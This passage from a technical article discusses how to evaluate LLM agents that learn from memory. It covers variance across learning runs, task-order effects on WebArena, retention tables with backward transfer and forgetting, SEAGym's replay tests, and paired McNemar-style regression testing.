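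### Repeating the learning run

Ye and colleagues at Salesforce then repeated the test with agents that learn, using Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank. GPT-5-mini both did the tasks and wrote the notes. The benchmarks were WebArena (812 tasks), VisualWebArena (910 web tasks that also require understanding images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software). After each task, the model writing the notes received the benchmark's pass or fail result. This should have made learning easier than in the original methods, which relied on a language model's judgement of success.

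Each method had three learning runs in the default order, which follows the benchmarks' task numbers. WebArena and VisualWebArena were also run in two shuffled orders, with three runs per order.

| Average success | WebArena | VisualWebArena | SCUBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8% | 54.9% | 29.7% |
| Agent Workflow Memory, default order | 54.1% | 54.5% | 28.0% |
| Agent Workflow Memory, two shuffled orders | 49.1%, 49.8% | 52.4%, 52.9% | – |
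| ReasoningBank, default order | 56.3% | 55.6% | 31.1% |
| ReasoningBank, two shuffled orders | 49.8%, 50.7% | 56.0%, 56.4% | – |

In the default order, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points on WebArena, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23). If memory made no difference, about 23% of such experiments would still show a gap at least this large. After three more runs of each, the averages were 55.6% with ReasoningBank and 54.2% without memory, and *p* fell to 0.07. ReasoningBank may well produce a small gain, but even six runs don't establish it.

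The overall gain also combines larger changes in opposite directions on different kinds of task. In the first three runs, ReasoningBank raised success on WebArena's shopping tasks from 45.8% to 52.8% and lowered it on map tasks from 53.2% to 48.6%. With six runs, some of these differences between kinds of task were statistically significant, in both directions.

Identical learning runs could end with very different scores. On the 180 tasks from the code-hosting site GitLab, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. On the map tasks, the gap grew from 2.8 to 8.3 points. On the shopping tasks, the gap was 3.2 points after the first three runs and 8.0 after six. The range is expected to widen with more runs, but this increase shows that three runs give little information about the worst case.

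### Why the order of tasks matters

Shuffling the WebArena tasks turned ReasoningBank's average gain of 1.5 points over the agent without memory into an average loss of 4.5 points. Agent Workflow Memory lost slightly more. The memory hurt performance after shuffling, because an agent that ignored its notes should have stayed near the no-memory score of 54.8%.

The default order starts with easier tasks. Ye and colleagues plotted the no-memory agent's success rate along the sequence, averaging 30 tasks at a time. In two of their three plots, the rate began at around 75% and fell below 40% after task 150. The researchers suggest that the benchmarks' builders wrote the simple tasks first. An agent that takes the tasks in this order gets early successes to learn from, which a real user's requests may not provide.

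Starting with easy tasks isn't always best, though. *Evo-Memory* (2025) compared easy-to-hard with hard-to-easy sequences and found that its own method, ReMem, did best when the hard tasks came first, with success rates of up to 94%. The paper's explanation is that lessons from hard tasks transfer better. Besides changing the order of difficulty, shuffling separates any similar tasks that were next to each other in the original list, so a lesson may no longer be recent, or the most relevant one retrieved, when the agent could use it. The Salesforce experiment can't distinguish between these effects.

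The size of the order effect varied too. Changing the task order didn't lower ReasoningBank's score on VisualWebArena. With two other models on WebArena, one shuffled order lowered its score from 40.5% to 37.0% (GPT-OSS-120B) and from 51.0% to 48.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Both models ended up scoring lower than they did without memory, though Gemini's score was only a point lower.

The study reports no shuffled runs for the agent without memory. Those runs would show whether task order affects scores even without memory. It shouldn't if the harness restores the websites between tasks. If the harness doesn't, one task could change a page that a later task depends on, and some of the loss would have nothing to do with memory.

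### How one accident spread through memory

One of the map tasks asked whether someone could drive from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The directions page failed to show a route. The agent took the coordinates from the page's URL and used the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere, to get 21.7 km. It multiplied this by about 1.3 to allow for roads, assumed typical speeds and answered yes. The grader only checked that the answer contained "yes", so the attempt counted as a success.

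The agent then stored the method as a "robust routing fallback". The method gives a rough estimate, which is good enough to tell whether a short drive takes less than an hour, but not to give the exact distance or travel time. Ye and colleagues found that the earlier the method entered the memory, the more often the agent retrieved it later. Whether it entered at all depended on chance events such as a page failing to load. They think this may have contributed to the wide spread on map tasks, but they didn't rerun the agent with the entry deleted, so how much it contributed is unknown.

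A grading error can spread in the same way. In another task, the agent correctly reported that a customer had spent $0.00 on a certain date, but the grader expected "0" and marked the answer wrong. The agent concluded that it should have looked for purchases under other accounts, and saved that advice. If the agent had reset after each task, the error would have affected only one task, but here the bad advice stayed in memory for later ones.

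Ye and colleagues suspected that the model writing the notes knew too little about the tasks and the environment. They gave it the grading criteria, reports of failed actions such as clicks, and a prompt that ruled out advice the agent couldn't follow, such as using an API. With all three additions, ReasoningBank's score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% on the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points on the second, while the default-order score held steady. Both shuffled scores remained below the no-memory score.

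The paper reports that this recovered 31% of the loss. Its averages give about 33% if the loss is measured from ReasoningBank's default-order score, and about 44% if it is measured from the no-memory score. Some of the recovery may be hard to reproduce, since deployed agents rarely have grading criteria. In one example, the criteria included the names of the correct products.

### Does memory make scores more variable?

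The paper's evidence that memory amplifies variation is weaker than its evidence that learning runs vary. Two memory methods and twelve groups of tasks give 24 comparisons with the no-memory agent. The standard deviation across three runs was higher with memory in 17 of them. If increases and decreases were equally likely, 17 or more increases would occur about 3% of the time (one-sided sign test). Two of the 24 comparisons were ties, and excluding them makes the result look stronger.

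But the test assumes 24 independent comparisons, and there were only twelve baselines, each used twice. If a baseline happens to vary unusually little, both memory methods will seem to have increased the variation. This probably happened with SCUBA's 158 administration tasks. The numbers of tasks completed in the three no-memory runs were within one of each other, even though about 40 tasks succeeded in some runs and failed in others. If those outcomes were independent, the standard deviation, by the paper's formula, should have been about 1.9 points rather than 0.3. With the two memory methods, it was 2.1 and 1.6 points. The paper reports these as increases of 600% and 429%, but both are close to what one would expect without memory.

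The shuffled runs don't show the same pattern. In the paper's detailed results, their spread exceeded the baseline's in only 17 of 36 comparisons. For ReasoningBank on WebArena, across the default order and one shuffled order, the spread rose in 8 of 12 cases with GPT-5-mini, 7 of 12 with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a test of a third memory method on office software, it rose in 10 of 16 cases.

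Memory probably amplifies chance differences in some settings, and the haversine note shows how it could, but these figures don't establish that it usually does. The size of the variation matters more when deciding how many runs to do, and it was large for all three models.

### Why the learning run is the unit that counts

Attempts in the same learning run share a memory, so their results are not independent. If an early note misleads the agent on map tasks, many of those tasks will fail together, largely because of that one unlucky note. Three learning runs on WebArena therefore provide less evidence than 2,436 independent attempts would, even though they contain that many attempts.

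Let *σ*² be the average variance of a single task's outcome, and *ρ* the average correlation between the outcomes of two tasks in the same run. The variance of the run's score over *N* tasks is roughly

(*σ*²/*N*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

If the agent resets between tasks, the correlation *ρ* between task scores is zero, and the variance of the average score shrinks as the benchmark grows. With 109 map tasks and a correlation of 0.05, the variance is 6.4 times what it would be with no correlation, so the standard deviation is about two and a half times as large. As the number of tasks *N* increases, the variance levels off at *ρσ*². After that, extra tasks barely help, and only more learning runs make the average more precise.

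A comparison of two learning procedures with *n* runs each therefore has a sample size of *n* per procedure. If the run scores have a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between the averages must reach about

*t* × *s* × √(2/*n*)

to be significant at the 5% level, where *t* depends on the number of runs. With three runs each and a standard deviation of 2 points, this is 2.78 × 2 × √(2/3), or about 4.5 points. With six runs each, it is about 2.6. Even then, a real difference of exactly that size would only be detected about half the time.

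Scores on a single group of WebArena tasks typically have a standard deviation of 2 points, but overall scores vary less because they average over more tasks. The *p*-values that Ye and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for the whole benchmark. With three runs, that puts the threshold at about 3 points. The 1.5-point gain is well below that. The losses under the two shuffled orders, 5.0 and 4.1 points, are above it if the shuffled runs vary about as much.

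Those losses still come from only two shuffled orders. Repeating an order three times shows how much results vary by chance within that order, but not how they would differ in a third order. A researcher would do better to use a new shuffle for each run to learn how a procedure does on tasks in random order. *EASE* (2026), for example, tests its method on six orders of the same 120 household tasks, starting each order with an empty memory.

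Pass@*k* has a related problem. It describes repeated attempts by the same system, but by task 500, three learning runs have produced three different memories. Suppose that after half of all learning runs, the agent solves a certain task 90% of the time, and after the other half, it solves the task 10% of the time. The average success rate is 50%, so if a researcher takes one attempt from each of three independent runs, the chance of at least one success is 87.5%. But a user has only one of these memories. Averaged over users, the chance that at least one of three attempts with the same memory succeeds is 63.5%, so the 87.5% figure overstates how much retrying would help.

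Ye and colleagues therefore report the average score over the three runs and the spread between them. They point out that one could also attempt each task three times within each of three learning runs. This would separate the two sources of variation, provided the extra attempts didn't write to memory. They considered it too expensive for their study, since it would cost nine times as much as a standard single run (about $25 for WebArena without memory).

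### Does freezing the memory solve the problem?

A simpler response is to stop the agent from learning during the test. If the memory can't change, it is just more text that the harness can add to the model's context. The system then stays the same throughout the test, so no task affects the next and the order of the tasks doesn't matter. Repeated attempts also test the same system, so pass@*k* and outcome consistency regain their usual meaning. On this view, a learning agent needs no special evaluation methods, because at any moment it is an ordinary agent with an unusually long prompt.

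Several recent papers test agents this way. *ManimAgent* (2026), on an agent that makes educational visuals, treats its results from frozen snapshots as its main evidence because they control for task order. *EvoDisco* (2026) leaves retrieval on during its final test but disables all writing and reorganising of memory. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) tests the same held-out tasks at several points in a learning run and excludes those attempts and their results from later updates, which keeps lessons from the test out of the memory.

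This view is largely right for a developer testing one snapshot, such as the shop's weekend memory. If the agent writes no notes during the week, the test measures the system customers will use. Chance still affects each attempt, as it does for any agent, and comparing the new snapshot with the old one requires a paired test on the same tasks.

Freezing an agent's memory before a test doesn't remove the effects of chance and task order on what it learned. In *The Past Is Prologue*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) put the learning tasks in five different shuffled orders, froze the memory at the end of each run and tested it on the same programming problems. With two standard memory methods, the final scores varied noticeably with the order. Some of that variation may be ordinary noise, since each order produced only one plotted score. But the agents weren't learning during these tests, so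 any real order effect must have come from the learning run. Judging a learning procedure therefore still takes many learning runs.

A frozen test also misses what happens when the agent starts writing to memory again. A snapshot taken before the airport task would contain no haversine note, and read-only tests of it could not show that the agent was about to adopt one and reuse it. Lin and colleagues therefore evaluate the whole evolving process, and *SEA-Eval* (2026) uses sequences of tasks as its main unit of evaluation.

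An evaluation can combine continued learning with read-only tests. *GenMem* (2026) lets one agent learn from a stream of tasks while a control with the same starting memory goes through the same stream without writing to memory. At intervals, both take a read-only test on separate tasks, so the measurement doesn't change the memory, and learning continues between tests. The paper repeats this with several random seeds and includes the variation between them in its error estimates, but it keeps the task order fixed, so its results apply to only one order.

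## How are learning and forgetting measured over a sequence of tasks?

A read-only test of one snapshot gives an agent's score at one moment. To find out what the agent has learned or forgotten, a tester has to repeat the same tests at several points in a learning run. Research on continual learning, in which a neural network trains on one task after another, has a standard way of recording the results that also works for agents, with a few changes.

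### The retention table

Suppose the agent's work falls into families of similar tasks, and its learning run into stages, such as a month of work or a round of consolidation. *R*(*t*, *i*) is the agent's score on family *i* after stage *t*. With the success probability *f* from earlier and *m* test tasks in the family,

*R*(*t*, *i*) = (100/*m*) Σ *f*(*W*, *H*, *M*ₜ, *x*)

where *M*ₜ is the memory snapshot at the end of stage *t* and the sum runs over the family's test tasks. Each row of the table describes one snapshot, and each column follows one skill over time.

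The shop's agent might handle mostly telephone orders in its first month, web orders in its second and returns in its third. At the end of each month, the shop would test it on all three tasks.

| Memory | Telephone orders | Web orders | Returns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 55 | 35 | 30 | 40 |
| After month 1 | 80 | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| After month 2 | 70 | 75 | 35 | 60 |
| After month 3 | 60 | 72 | 78 | 70 |

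The average rises ten points every month, even though the score on telephone orders falls from 80 to 60. Comparing the last row with the no-memory baseline doesn't reveal the loss either, because 60 is still above the baseline's 55.

### Transfer and forgetting

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed three summaries of such a table for image classifiers that learn a sequence of tasks. They assume *T* stages, with the learner practising family *i* in stage *i*. The final average is the mean of the last row:

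*A* = (1/*T*) Σ *R*(*T*, *i*)

For the shop, this is (60 + 72 + 78)/3 = 70.

Backward transfer measures what later learning did to earlier skills. For each old family, it takes the final score and subtracts the score straight after the agent practised that family, which is *R*(*i*, *i*) on the table's diagonal. The last family has no later stage that could affect it, so the average covers the other *T* − 1:

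*B* = (1/(*T* − 1)) Σ [*R*(*T*, *i*) − *R*(*i*, *i*)], for *i* from 1 to *T* − 1

Telephone orders contribute 60 − 80 = −20 and web orders 72 − 75 = −3, so backward transfer is −11.5. A positive value would mean that later work had improved the old skills.

Forward transfer measures whether earlier learning helps with a family before the agent has practised it. It uses the score just before the family's own stage, minus a baseline *b*ᵢ:

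*F* = (1/(*T* − 1)) Σ [*R*(*i* − 1, *i*) − *b*ᵢ], for *i* from 2 to *T*

The baseline for forward transfer in a neural network is its score with random initial weights. For an agent, it should be the score with no memory, because the underlying model can already do much of the work without notes. Before practising web orders, the shop's agent scored 40 on them, compared with 35 with no memory. Before practising returns, it scored 35, compared with 30 with no memory. Both gains are 5 points, so forward transfer is +5.

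Researchers often report forgetting as well, which compares the final score with the best earlier one:

*G* = (1/(*T* − 1)) Σ [max *R*(*t*, *i*) − *R*(*T*, *i*)], with the maximum over *t* < *T*

Forgetting is (20 + 3)/2 = 11.5 and backward transfer is −11.5. They differ only in sign because both old skills scored highest right after their own month. If the score on telephone orders had risen to 90 in month 2 before falling to 60, forgetting would be 16.5 and backward transfer would still be −11.5.

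This measure overstates losses because it compares against the best earlier score. The drops from peak scores in the OpenCode runs were overstated for the same reason. With two earlier scores and a standard deviation of 5 points per score, an agent that never changes will seem to lose about 3 points on average. Backward transfer doesn't have this bias.

Backward transfer and forgetting are averages over families, so they can also hide a loss in one family. A 20-point loss on telephone orders and a 20-point gain on web orders would give a backward transfer of zero. It's safer to publish the whole table, or at least the largest drop in any family.

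The diagonal also requires each family to have its own stage. Cai, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning*, point out that continual-learning research often relies on predefined boundaries between tasks, while real tasks arrive without them. A real shop gets telephone orders, web orders and returns every day, so its agent doesn't learn web orders in any one month. A tester there can instead compare each row with the first row or, to check for regressions, with the previous row.

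### Filling in the table

The test must not teach the agent anything, or each row would change the rows below it. A tester can avoid this as follows:

1. Test the agent with an empty memory store, for the baseline row.
2. Let it learn for one stage, then pause and save a snapshot of the memory.
3. Load a copy of the snapshot with writing switched off, and run every family's test tasks on it.
4. Record the scores, and discard the copy together with everything the agent produced during the test.
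5. Resume learning from the original memory, and repeat from step 2.

Switching off writing to memory has to include small, easily overlooked updates, such as changes to the counters attached to each entry in Agentic Context Engineering. The tester also has to keep test transcripts out of the past sessions that Anthropic's dreaming later receives, or lessons from the test would end up in the notes. If a harness can't switch off writing, the tester can give each test task a fresh copy of the snapshot. The tester also has to reset the websites or files that the agent works on to the same state before each attempt.

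In principle, the no-memory baseline needs only one set of runs, since an empty store doesn't change. Repeating those runs at the end is a precaution that takes little effort. If the score without memory has also moved, something other than memory probably changed, such as the model behind the provider's API or the website used in the test.

Filling the whole table takes many attempts. With 50 test tasks in each of the three families and three attempts at each task, one row takes 450 attempts. The shop has only one memory, so its four rows take 1,800. A researcher testing the learning procedure over five runs needs 15 snapshot rows and one baseline row, or 7,200 attempts. If the agent learns from 50 tasks a month, learning takes only 750 attempts across all five runs.

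The final average and backward transfer together need only five of the nine cells below the baseline, those in the last row and on the diagonal. Measuring forgetting also requires the scores between the diagonal and the last row, as does finding out which month caused a drop.

### Scores over a stream of tasks

*Evo-Memory* uses a method that takes less compute, recording how well the agent does on each task as it learns. The benchmark turns existing datasets, from exam questions to household chores, into sequences of tasks. After each task, the agent finds out whether it succeeded and updates its memory. The paper reports the agent's success over the whole sequence, the number of steps it needed, and how much its results change when the tasks are reordered.

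The models date from 2024 and 2025. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, average success over four interactive environments was 24% for the plain baseline, 49% for the "History" baseline that the paper uses in most comparisons, and 78% for ReMem, the paper's own method. ReMem lets the agent discard unhelpful past experiences while working on a task. ReMem also cut the average number of steps in ALFWorld, a household simulation, from 22.6 to 11.5. Gains correlated with how similar a dataset's tasks were to each other, at 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

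Performance depended heavily on what the harness stored. ExpRAG, a simpler method that shows the agent similar past attempts, solved 59% of the ALFWorld tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the main experiment, but only 25% when the memory also held failed attempts. ReMem's success rate fell less, from 66% to 57%.

Average success can rise while success on one set of tasks falls. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReMem raised average success from the plain baseline's 27% to 50%, but success in BabyAI, a set of navigation puzzles on a grid, fell from 61% to 53%. The drop seems to come from something ReMem shares with the other methods rather than from anything it learned, so it probably isn't forgetting. The History baseline scored 52% on BabyAI, and every other method except the plain baseline scored between 48% and 56%.

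The paper also plots success over the task stream, but according to its caption, these plots are not learning curves. Each point covers different tasks from the last, so a falling line may only mean that the tasks got harder. The agent would have to attempt the same tasks again to show whether it had got worse or the tasks had got harder.

*AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experience from one kind of work interferes with another. It built streams of tasks from six benchmarks, using 50 tasks from each. The benchmarks cover everyday apps, function calls, web research, expert-level exam questions, software repair and customer service. The study tested three models with five learning methods. The agents were not given the correct answers and had to judge their own attempts.

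Agents received the tasks in one of three settings. In the isolated setting, a separate agent with its own memory handled each benchmark. In the sequential setting, one agent worked through all six benchmarks in a fixed order and kept its memory throughout. In the interleaved setting, one agent received all 300 tasks in mixed order.

| Setting | Average gain over no memory | Configurations that beat no memory |
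|---|---|---|
| Isolated | +1.37 points | 34 of 45 |
| Sequential | +0.75 points | 28 of 45 |
| Interleaved | +0.90 points | 28 of 45 |

The gains depended more on the model. Averaged over three runs, memory helped Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 of 15 combinations of method and setting, Claude Opus 4.7 in 13 and GPT-5.4 in 4. Yan and colleagues suggest that a weaker model fails too often to collect experience worth keeping. The type of memory also mattered. Agentic Context Engineering, which puts its notes directly in the prompt, gained 2.28 points in the isolated setting and lost 1.26 in the interleaved one. The three methods that retrieve only relevant entries all did best in the interleaved setting.

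Most of these differences are small compared with the noise. The sequential stream begins with AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday apps, so on those tasks the sequential and isolated agents both start with an empty memory and follow the same task order. Their average scores still differ by up to 2.4 points. The no-memory baseline is even less reliable. Its scores outside AppWorld are all multiples of 2%, as one would expect from a single run of 50 tasks. All 15 comparisons for a model use that baseline, so one lucky or unlucky run would shift them all in the same direction. This may partly explain the contrast between Gemini and GPT-5.4.

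The detailed results include more cases where the average score rose but the score on one benchmark fell. In the isolated setting, the memory method A-Mem raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 63.9% to 65.8%, but lowered its score on the HLE exam questions from 38.0% to 27.3%. With GPT-5.4, all 15 combinations scored below the baseline on AppWorld, including the four that raised the overall average.

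These are losses compared with having no memory. In the isolated setting they can't be forgetting, because the agent that answered HLE questions had seen nothing else. Comparing the sequential and isolated settings gives a rough measure of forward transfer, which is whether memories from earlier benchmarks help or hinder the agent on the next one. But the sequential agent never goes back to AppWorld after finishing the other five benchmarks, so its scores would be the same even if it had lost everything it learned there.

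### Does the agent use what it stored?

A drop in the retention table can mean either that the agent lost a piece of knowledge or that it still has it and fails to use it. *StreamMemBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether personal assistants keep knowledge and whether they use it. Its data come from six people who wore recording devices for a week. The researchers divided the recordings into 3,347 five-minute segments and extracted 7,760 pieces of evidence about the wearers, such as preferences, plans and commitments.

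Each piece of evidence comes with two requests that need it but don't mention it. Suppose a recording shows the wearer telling a friend that she can't eat nuts. The first request might be to plan a dinner, and the second to pack food for a hike. After the first answer, a simulated user confirms it or supplies the missing fact, and the agent answers again. The exchange goes into memory, and the agent then gets the second request. One measure is whether the evidence reached the memory. The others are scores for the first answer, the corrected answer and the answer to the second request.

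| System (with DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | Evidence in memory | Used in first answer | Used after correction | Used in second request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from the raw recordings | 100% | 28% | 76% | 61% |
| A-Mem | 100% | 35% | 85% | 65% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 35% | 72% | 41% |
| MemOS | 68% | 3% | 77% | 4% |

MemOS stored about two thirds of the evidence but used almost none of it. Liu and colleagues inspected some of its failures and found that the facts were often in the memory but retrieval didn't return them, which a tester who only read the notes would have missed.

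The agents' second answers are better than their first, but that alone doesn't prove that they learned from feedback, because the second request might be easier. To check, the researchers split 160 test runs into two branches that started from the same saved memory. One branch was read-only and answered the second request without a record of the first exchange, while the other saved that exchange before answering.

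Success was 23.1% on the first request. On the second, it was 27.5% without the saved exchange and 40.6% with it, so saving the exchange accounts for about 13 points of the 17.5-point increase. Most of that gain came after corrections, in which the simulated user had just stated the missing fact, so the test measures recall of recent feedback more than learning a general skill.

The benchmark compares evidence from early, middle and late in the recordings. When the agent retrieved from the raw recordings, it used the evidence in its first answer steadily less often as the store grew, although the evidence was always there. This suggests that retrieval gets harder, but it doesn't measure forgetting, because each test directly follows the segment with the evidence. The benchmark never tests the agent on day seven on something it used successfully on day one.

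### Going back to earlier tasks

*SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to filling in the retention table. Its evaluation environment saves snapshots of the agent during a learning run and tests these frozen copies on several sets of tasks. Some tests replay tasks that the agent learned from, and others use held-out tasks of the same kinds or from different subjects. The agent never learns from the test results.

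In the main experiment, agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash learned from 80 tasks. These combined command-line work from a benchmark called Terminal-Bench with mathematics and physics questions from HLE. The agents went through them five times in batches of 20, with an update after each batch, for 20 updates in all. The researchers compared three methods:

- Agentic Context Engineering adds written advice to the prompt.
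- TF-GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and stores the lessons.
- AHE also rewrites parts of the harness, including its tools and program code.

| Method | Validation (35 tasks) | Held-out, same kinds (55 tasks) | Held-out, other subjects (80 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | 40.0% → 57.1% | 40.0% → 49.1% | 22.5% → 28.8% |
| Agentic Context Engineering | 37.1% → 40.0% | 30.9% → 34.5% | 22.5% → 25.0% |
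| TF-GRPO | 31.4% → 48.6% | 30.9% → 34.5% | 26.3% → 23.8% |

The second score in each pair comes from the snapshot that did best on the validation tasks used to track progress. Selecting snapshots this way favours those that got lucky on validation, so the held-out columns are more trustworthy. Most of TF-GRPO's large validation gain did not carry over to the held-out tasks.

Many of the differences amount to only one or two tasks. Agentic Context Engineering's gain of 2.9 points on validation is one task out of 35. In four AHE runs that differed only in batch size, the starting agent solved between 13 and 15 of those 35 tasks before any learning. AHE's gains of five tasks on each held-out set are more convincing, but they come from one learning run.

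The replay tests cover only AHE. Zheng and colleagues ran the starting agent and five later snapshots on all 80 learning tasks.

| Snapshot | Tasks solved (of 80) | Runtime errors |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 34 | 4 |
| After update 4 | 38 | 7 |
| After update 8 | 37 | 8 |
| After update 12 | 42 | 6 |
| After update 16 | 6 | 66 |
| After update 20 (final) | 43 | 5 |

To see what lies behind the totals, they compared the sets of tasks that each snapshot solved. If *S*₀ is the set solved at the start and *S* the set solved by a later snapshot, then the rate of forgetting is

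|*S*₀ \ *S*| / |*S*₀|

where *S*₀ \ *S* contains the tasks in *S*₀ that are missing from *S*. The corresponding rate of fixing is the share of initially failed tasks that the later snapshot solves. The final agent solved 13 of the 46 tasks that the starting agent had failed, or 28%, and failed 4 of the 34 that it had solved, or 12%.

The paper's summary table uses another measure of forgetting, the drop in average replay score, with any improvement counted as zero. By this measure, the final agent's forgetting is zero because its total rose from 34 to 43. The four tasks it lost appear only in the task-by-task comparison.

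Only one of the four tasks looks clearly like a lost skill, because the agent failed it in every test after the start. The agent solved two others at the start, failed them after update 4, solved them after update 8 and failed them again after update 12, which could easily happen with tasks it solves about half the time. It solved the fourth task in the first four tests, but the last two ended in a runtime error. The 13 gains may not all be newly learned skills, for similar reasons.

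Testing took more attempts than learning. The main AHE run used about 1.1 billion tokens over 720 attempts, 400 for learning and 320 for testing. The six replay tests added another 480 attempts, and would have needed 1,440 at three attempts per task.

### How an edit to the harness broke almost every task

Between updates 12 and 16, AHE's replay score fell from 42 to 6 tasks, and 66 of the 80 attempts ended in runtime errors. A forgotten skill normally leads to wrong answers, so this many crashes suggested a fault in the program. Zheng and colleagues traced it to changes the agent had made to its own harness code.

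The code was middleware, which runs between the model and the rest of the harness. It inserted reminders into the conversation, for example to check an answer before submitting it or to recover from a failed tool call. The harness required every message to be an object of a certain type, with its text divided into blocks, but the edited middleware inserted messages in a different format. The harness stopped with an error when it tried to process the conversation, for instance to count its tokens. This affected both command-line tasks and physics questions, because both received reminders.

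The repair took two updates. Update 19 changed the messages to the right type but left their content as plain text. Update 20 put the text into the required blocks. In the batches of learning tasks, success recovered from 1 of 20 to 10 of 20. On the replay tasks, the final snapshot solved 38 that the broken snapshot had failed, and failed one that the broken snapshot had solved. Errors fell from 66 to 5.

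So the skills were never lost. The fault was in the harness, *H* in the formula for an agent's chance of success, whereas a bad lesson would be a fault in the memory, *M*. Agents that only rewrite notes can't break their message format in this way, so the collapse is not evidence that written memory is fragile. A bad note is also harder to notice, because it usually affects a group of similar tasks and produces plausible wrong answers without an error message.

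The episode shows how much a final score can depend on when the run stops. If this run had stopped after update 19, the researchers would have reported a broken agent. Another AHE run, which learned only from HLE questions, did end with a broken agent. Its snapshot after the third pass through the tasks solved 47.3% of the main experiment's held-out tasks of the same kind. In the last pass, a similar message fault stopped every task, and the final snapshot scored 0% on all its tests.

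The comparison of batch sizes has the same weakness. The run with batches of 20 gained 17.1 points on validation, while the runs with batches of 10 and 80 lost 14.3 and 17.1 points. Zheng and colleagues suggest that batches of 20 struck the best balance between variety and careful analysis. But each size was run only once, and in the run with batches of 10, a configuration error kept all ten tasks in the last batch from starting. The scores may mostly reflect which runs happened to end with a working harness.

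### Could these benchmarks detect a lost skill?

An agent like the shop's, whose average rises while an old skill disappears, would pass most of these tests.

| Benchmark | Return to earlier tasks | Would the loss show? |
|---|---|---|
| *Evo-Memory* | None; the agent meets each task once per stream | No. Scores by dataset can show that memory does worse than a baseline, but not that the agent has lost something it learned |
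| AgentStream | None; the sequential agent moves on after each benchmark | No, for the same reason |
| StreamMemBench | One related request, straight after the feedback | Only if the agent loses the information almost at once |
| SEAGym | Replay of all learning tasks at six points | Yes, in the task-by-task comparison, but not in the average |

AgentStream would need the fewest changes, because its sequential setting already has one stage per family. After each of the first five stages, a tester could run a read-only test on that stage's 50 tasks, then test all 300 tasks at the end. This would add 550 attempts to a run of 300 and measure backward transfer for five families. The agent would have learned from these same tasks, so its notes might contain their solutions. A second set of held-out tasks would be a better test of the skill.

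Even the replay tests in SEAGym can only indicate possible skill losses. They use one attempt per task and one learning run, so they can't distinguish a lost skill from a task the agent solves only on some attempts.

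## How can a real regression be told from chance?

An agent that fails a task it solved last month may have lost a skill or failed by chance. To tell which, a tester needs to compare agents that differ only in their memory and estimate how many failures chance alone would produce.

### A paired comparison

In a paired comparison, the tester runs the agent several times on each task with the old memory snapshot and several times with the new one, using the same harness and model version. The tester keeps memory writes off and resets the environment before every attempt. Because the tasks are the same, neither snapshot can benefit from an easier set.

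The old snapshot's results should be as recent as the new one's. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) regraded 1,929 archived pieces of work by coding agents without rerunning the agents. In 23 cases, the archived verdict differed from all six new ones, and seven of those differences disappeared on a second computer. The agents' code was the same each time, so the grading environment must have caused the differences. A tester who compares new attempts with last month's stored scores could mistake such a change for a regression.

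Outcomes still vary when random sampling is turned off, so an agent still needs several attempts at each task. Turning it off can also change how well the agent does. A model tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 31.4% of its tasks at a temperature of one and 20.4% at zero, where temperature is the setting for how randomly the model picks tokens.

### Counting wins and losses

Suppose the shop tries each snapshot once on 100 enquiries. The old memory solves 70 and the new one solves 73.

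| | New memory solves it | New memory fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old memory solves it | 64 | 6 |
| Old memory fails | 9 | 21 |

The score has risen by three points, but the agent now fails six of the 70 enquiries it handled before, or 8.6%. The 15 enquiries that only one version solved are the discordant pairs, with nine wins for the new memory and six losses. The change in score depends only on wins minus losses, so three wins and no losses would also give 73, as would 30 wins and 27 losses.

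Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use discordant pairs to check whether a compressed language model has become less accurate. Their method is an exact, one-sided version of a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. It begins by assuming that the change made no difference. If the agent solves a task with probability *p* under either memory, then

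P(win) = (1 − *p*) × *p*

P(loss) = *p* × (1 − *p*)

The two are equal for any *p*, so each discordant pair is like the toss of a fair coin, whether the task is easy or hard. Tasks with the same result under both memories drop out of the calculation. With *w* wins among *m* discordant pairs, the probability of getting at least that many wins by chance is

p-value = Σ C(*m*, *k*) / 2ᵐ, for *k* from *w* to *m*

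where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pairs out of *m*. For nine wins in 15 pairs, this is 9,949/32,768, or about 0.30. An update that changed nothing would do at least this well in 30% of tests, so the three-point rise is weak evidence of a gain. To test for a loss, the tester counts losses instead. The chance of six or more losses in 15 is 0.85, so there is no evidence of an overall decline either.

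For a given number of discordant pairs, the p-value depends heavily on the split between wins and losses. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a paper on deciding whether to accept an update, compares two results with eight discordant pairs each. Eight wins and no losses give a p-value of 1/256, or about 0.004, while five wins and three losses give 93/256, or about 0.36.

The same test applies to SEAGym's replay experiment, in which the final agent gained 13 tasks and lost 4. The p-value is 0.025, which is fairly good evidence that this agent does better overall on the replayed tasks.

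Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. If the shop treated 70% and 73% as results from two unrelated sets of 100 enquiries, the standard error of the difference (its typical chance variation) would be 6.4 points. With pairing, it is 3.9 points. Kübler and colleagues used pairing to detect a drop of only 0.79 points in a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with a p-value of 0.00002, but this took 25,282 questions, far more than most agent tests can include.

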